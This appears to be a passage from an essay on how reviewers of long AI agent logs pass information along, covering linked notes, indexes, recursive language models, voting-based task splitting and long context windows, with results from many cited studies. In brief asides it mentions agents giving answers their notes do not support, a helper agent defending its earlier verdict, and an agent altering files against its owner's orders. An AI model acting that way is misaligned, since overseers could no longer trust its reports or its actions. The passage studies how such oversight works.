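Linking a note to the log corrects distortions better than omissions. Suppose Ines spends a few minutes linking each sentence of her note to the log entry behind it. This adds no work for Ruth until she opens a link. "The change is safe" would lead to the test report, where the agent said it couldn't confirm how the real bank behaves. The sentence about reference numbers would lead to the manual page that gives the 24-hour limit, but that sentence is true and looks complete, so Ruth has little reason to open the link. If Ines had left out the reference numbers, there would be no link to open.

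Ought had a more basic reason for using references, which it explained in a 2018 talk. Nobody can ask in plain text why a character in a book crashed the car, because the worker answering would need the whole book. Ought's question-answering tools therefore let people put *pointers* in their messages. A pointer stands for another message of any length, and the next worker can open it with a "view" command or pass it on unopened. Since that message can contain further pointers, a worker can open one chapter without opening the rest of the book.

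Pointers let one worker send another any amount of material, but the recipient can still read only so much in fifteen minutes. Ought expected particular trouble with ideas that people learn slowly, such as those needed for a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A newcomer with a pointer to the first half of the book can open every page but hasn't practiced the material. Ought had run only informal tests with single users at that stage, so it didn't know how often workers would open the pointers they needed.

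AI agents also write notes with links to their sources. *AWM* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about long documents. Even when the software gave an agent the right pages, a reader with only the agent's notes answered correctly 30% to 36% of the time. Notes by a stronger model raised this to about 44%. Agents sometimes gave correct answers that their notes did not support, and a supervisor could check those only by going back to the pages.

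### Knowing that there is something to look up

Access to the record doesn't help a reviewer who thinks she already has what she needs. Some of the programming agents that Woolford and Suzuki studied had a tool for recovering what compaction had removed. One agent correctly named the question it had been working on, but worked out a new answer instead of retrieving the old one, and reached a different conclusion. Another recovered its earlier searches but not the conclusions it had drawn from them. It wrote "Now I have the complete context" and built a keyboard shortcut instead of the add-on it had planned.

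An index can show a reader that there is something to find. In *Knowing the Store*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) give the example of a user who plans a hike and later cancels it. An assistant that retrieves the plan but not the cancellation will answer wrongly. Mullick and Tüzün gave AI models an index that listed the names of stored items and how many were current, replaced, withdrawn or out of date, but not what the items said. The models had to judge whether the store held something they must no longer rely on. Each of the 148 questions was paired with three versions of the store, so the models couldn't work out the answer from the question's wording alone.

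The score was the chance that a model rated a store with such an item as more suspect than one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.84 when the index named only the replaced items, and 0.91 when it named everything that was no longer valid. A simple program that compared the question with the names scored 0.77 and 0.88 in the same two cases, so most of the benefit seems to come from what the index contains rather than from the model's skill at reading it. When the index used an existing memory system's own labels, the scores of two smaller models and the program fell by 0.11 to 0.16.

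The stores were artificial, and the experiment measured whether models noticed a problem, not whether they answered better. Still, it suggests a simple improvement for the shop. If Ruth's file had contained the line "time limits: bank reference numbers", she would probably have looked up the limit before approving a retry after 48 hours. Ines could have written that line without foreseeing the timetable, if somebody had thought of "time limits" as a heading.

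Searching the record takes work and can turn up outdated information. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents searching old records often got outdated and current values together, with no dates to tell them apart, and sometimes chose the outdated one. Ruth could similarly find the agent's first attempt at the payment program and mistake it for the final version. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), agents that had lost part of their history made an average of 73 tool calls. Restoring the information they could have looked up halved the number of calls and raised the task completion rate from 66% to 80%. Restoring the parts of their history that no single query could recover raised completion by 12 points but hardly changed the number of calls. A reviewer also can't look up everything her predecessor knew. For example, Ines's unease about timing was never in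 the log.

### Asking the earlier reviewer

Questions also weaken the premise that a writer cannot tell which facts will matter, because she can learn from them what the next reviewer needs. Ruth doesn't need to know about the 24-hour limit to ask a useful question. She can describe her decision and ask whether anything Ines read bears on a retry after 48 hours. But the release settings run to several hundred lines, and the timetable looked routine. If Ruth asks about every line, or sends Ines the whole file, Ines ends up doing Ruth's review as well as her own.

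Among people, asking the earlier reviewer a question interrupts them and works only while they are available. At Yale, the day team had usually gone home. An AI reviewer can remain available with little more than storage for its history. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a main agent keeps a reference to each helper it starts and can use it to ask follow-up questions, even after compaction has shortened the main agent's own history. The helper may still miss the relevant fact in its history or defend its earlier verdict. If Ruth asks Ines whether the change is safe, Ines will probably repeat that it is. Ruth would do better to ask what the agent tested and against what, which also preserves some of the benefit of fresh eyes.

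### Overlapping reviewers and a single reviewer

Overlapping shifts let two people work on the same case for a while. A half-hour overlap adds about 6% to the cost of an eight-hour shift. During the overlap, the outgoing person can point at things she would struggle to describe, so this is one of the few remedies that might pass on tacit knowledge. It works best for problems that come up while both people are present.

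Reviewers can also overlap in what they read. Suppose ten reviewers split a 1,000-page record equally. If each also reads the last 20 pages of the previous reviewer's part, the total reading rises by 18%, but only facts within about 20 pages of each other are sure to reach the same person. To ensure that some reviewer sees any two given facts, the organiser could assign every pair of parts to a different reviewer. That takes 45 reviewers reading 200 pages each, or nine times the original reading. Doing the same for any three facts takes 120 reviewers and 36 times the original reading. Overlap can therefore bring scattered facts together, but the amount of reading rises steeply with the number of facts one reviewer must see.

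With a single reviewer, nobody has to write a note, but the review takes longer. One person would need ten days to read a record that ten people working at once could read in one. The reviewer may also tire, leave the company, or grow attached to her first impression. In hospitals, trials of longer shifts found little difference in patient outcomes. Continuity seems to have some value, but probably not enough to justify relying on an exhausted reviewer.

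### Recursive Language Models

A computer can reread a record far more cheaply than a person can. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that does so each time a question comes up:

1. Software stores the text outside the main model's context window. The model sees only the question, a short extract, the length of the text and instructions for reaching the rest.
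2. The model writes small programs that search the text or cut it into pieces.
3. These programs send pieces to fresh calls of a model, each with a question about its piece.
4. The programs store the replies, and the main model combines them into an answer.

The fresh readers start after the question is known, so nobody has to predict which facts will matter. Ruth could have asked them to search all of Ines's log for anything that restricts when a retry is safe. But someone must search or reread the record for each new question.

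The tests included four tasks. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions about large bodies of code. In another, it answered questions that required facts from several of 1,000 documents. In the labelling task, it had to classify nearly every line of a long list and then compare totals. In the pairs task, it had to find every pair of users on a list who met some condition. The scores are for GPT-5, out of 100.

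| Method | Code | Documents | Labelling | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything at once | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarise repeatedly | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Programming agent with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model without fresh calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model with fresh calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The recursive model beat summarising on every task, but the comparison was unfair to summaries because a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote them. Reading everything at once scored zero on the documents because they didn't fit in the context window. An ordinary programming agent with the text in a file did slightly better than the recursive model on code and documents, so access to the record seems to matter more than fresh readers for finding a few facts. Fresh readers helped most when nearly every line needed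 a judgement, and they raised the labelling score from 36 to 56. The pairs result partly reflects the length of the answer, since a program can print thousands of pairs that a model would struggle to write out.

Average costs ranged from $0.11 to $0.99 per question, compared with $0.13 to $1.31 for summarising, but a few runs cost far more. How a model first split a task mattered a lot, though models often recovered from a bad split. In one run, an open model called Qwen3-Coder built an answer from its helpers' replies, repeated the work several times, and then gave a different answer that was wrong.

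A later study, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), reports that the method often did worse than simply reading the text when the text was shorter than about 131,000 tokens. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), the method improved complex reasoning but did worse on simple searches, and letting helpers call further helpers made the results much worse. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's score for pairs rose from 58 to 76 with more layers, while Qwen3-Coder often did worse because it made more programming errors and its helpers repeated them. Adding layers may therefore require a more reliable model.

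*DAR* (2026) tested a task closer to judging, in which models applied written rules to particular cases. On a set of airline problems, GPT-5.1 was right 86% of the time when it read everything directly and 12.5% of the time as a recursive model. Its accuracy fell from 69% to 11% on numerical legal questions, but only from 70% to 68% on yes-or-no questions. The system was limited to ten rounds and 50 calls, and such a large fall may be partly due to the software. Even so, a supervisor shouldn't assume that a method for searching long texts will also work for applying rules to a case.

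Fresh calls can also lose the reasons behind their answers. In the stricter design of *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each call has access only to its own working text and returns only its answer. That keeps every context short, but any uncertainty is lost unless the call includes it in the answer.

### A million moves without an error

For some tasks, a fresh worker needs neither the record nor anyone to ask. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

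A fresh agent made each move. It received a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned its own move and the new position. Several copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The software also threw out answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of confusion.

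If each answer is right with probability $p$, and there is only one likely wrong answer, the answer that first gets $k$ votes ahead is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chance of finishing a million moves correctly without voting is practically zero. With a lead of three votes, each move goes wrong about once in a billion times, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1%. This assumes that the errors are independent, which was nearly but not entirely true. A few moves were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds, but the system made every move correctly.

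The note could be short because the position on the board provides all the necessary context. Each disk is on one of three pegs, and the rules fix the order on each peg, so about 32 bits are enough to identify one of the $3^{20}$ possible positions. The previous move is also useful because the strategy moves the smallest disk on every second turn. Checking the solution is just as easy to divide, since a reviewer who knows the position can tell whether a move is legal.

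The first premise of the central argument, that a judgement depends on facts scattered through the record, does not hold when a reviewer can judge the work from its final state alone. Most oversight also requires knowing how that state came about. For example, two agents could leave a company's files in exactly the same state, one with the owner's permission and the other against her orders. A reviewer who sees only the final state cannot tell which agent did wrong.

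Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models can carry out a strategy, not find one, and that some important tasks may be hard to split up this way. They also suggest that agents with tiny tasks would be easier to audit and less able to cooperate in causing harm. That is plausible, but an agent that sees only one move would also have trouble noticing that the moves add up to something harmful.

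### Notes written for a known question

Training can make models better at writing notes that a later reader will rely on. In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model read a long text in pieces of 5,000 tokens. After each piece, it replaced its old note with a new one of at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words. After the last piece, it answered a question using only the final note. Training rewarded the model only if that answer was right, and credited the reward to every note in the chain.

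The larger trained model answered 80% of questions correctly when the text had 7,000 tokens and 71% when it had 3.5 million, which required rewriting its notes about 700 times. An untrained model of the same size with a million-token window fell from 60% to zero by 896,000 tokens. It made little difference whether the important facts came early or late. Without training, the notes got much worse as the text grew, and on a second set of questions about shorter texts they barely helped or even did harm.

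The model also had the question while it read every piece. Alice in the INDEX problem does not have the question, and *Context Compaction Theory* points out that an agent whose history is about to be compacted does not have it either. Yu and colleagues did not test their model without the question, so their results don't show how much it helped, though it made a large difference in OpenAI's work on novels.

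An overseer can often supply at least part of the question. If the first reviewer of the invoice log is asked "Did the agent delete anything without permission?", she knows to keep every email about deleting files. A broader question, such as "Did the agent do anything wrong?", gives her much less guidance about what to keep.

Even a trained model may discard a fact before its importance is clear. In *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025), the model can search all its earlier notes as well as read the latest one. It can then recover a fact that a later note dropped, but not one that no note recorded. An organisation could give human reviewers the same ability by keeping every note in a relay, at almost no cost.

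### Longer reading windows

Many current models can read a million tokens at once, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Splitting the record may still be worthwhile, because a model can't always use everything that fits in its window. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small model always found a fact at a fixed place in the text, even when the text was 28,000 tokens long. When it had to follow a value through six changes, it succeeded only about 30% of the time at 16,000 tokens. Ruth's decision was more like the second task, because she had to combine a limit in one place with a timetable in another.

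Much larger models have trouble with longer inputs. *ATLAS* (2026) compared tests of up to 128,000 tokens with tests of up to a million. On the longer tests, several models' scores for retrieving facts or answering questions fell by more than 40%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval score fell from 85 to 50. Scores for understanding code fell less. Longer context windows seem to have raised the length at which attention fails, and that length depends on the task.

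A long history can also distract a model that keeps working on its own. In *No Reset* (2026), agents worked through a series of tasks in one session. When they kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history, every model did worse, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15 percentage points. On another set of tasks, compacting the history very early also hurt performance, by 2 to 12 points. Much of the history concerned other tasks, so the effect might be smaller for a reviewer who stays with one case.

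In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can do without long context windows if they write frequent notes and read selectively. With Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequent compaction changed accuracy on long tasks by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. When the models had to start afresh after every action, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on software repairs fell only from 84.4% to 82.4%, and Opus 4.5's hardly changed. On questions about long texts, searching the text in files was nearly always at least as accurate as reading everything at once, and by their estimate at least four times cheaper.

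*EdgeBench* (2026) found the opposite on 42 tasks that ran for 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 could keep notes and files with either a 200,000-token or a million-token window, but with the larger window it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher at the end. Task length may explain the disagreement. In the software repairs that Belcak and colleagues used, a typical full history reached only 18,000 to 32,000 tokens, so there was much less history to lose.

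Reading the full history also takes more tokens. In *When Does Memory Help?*, replaying it was accurate but used 2.7 times as many tokens, and it still failed when a task required combining several facts. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need old details that compaction discards. They store every message where the agent can search it, but this helps only when something prompts the agent to search. These experiments also measured how well agents did tasks or answered questions, and the agents could go back to files that a reviewer with only a note would not have.
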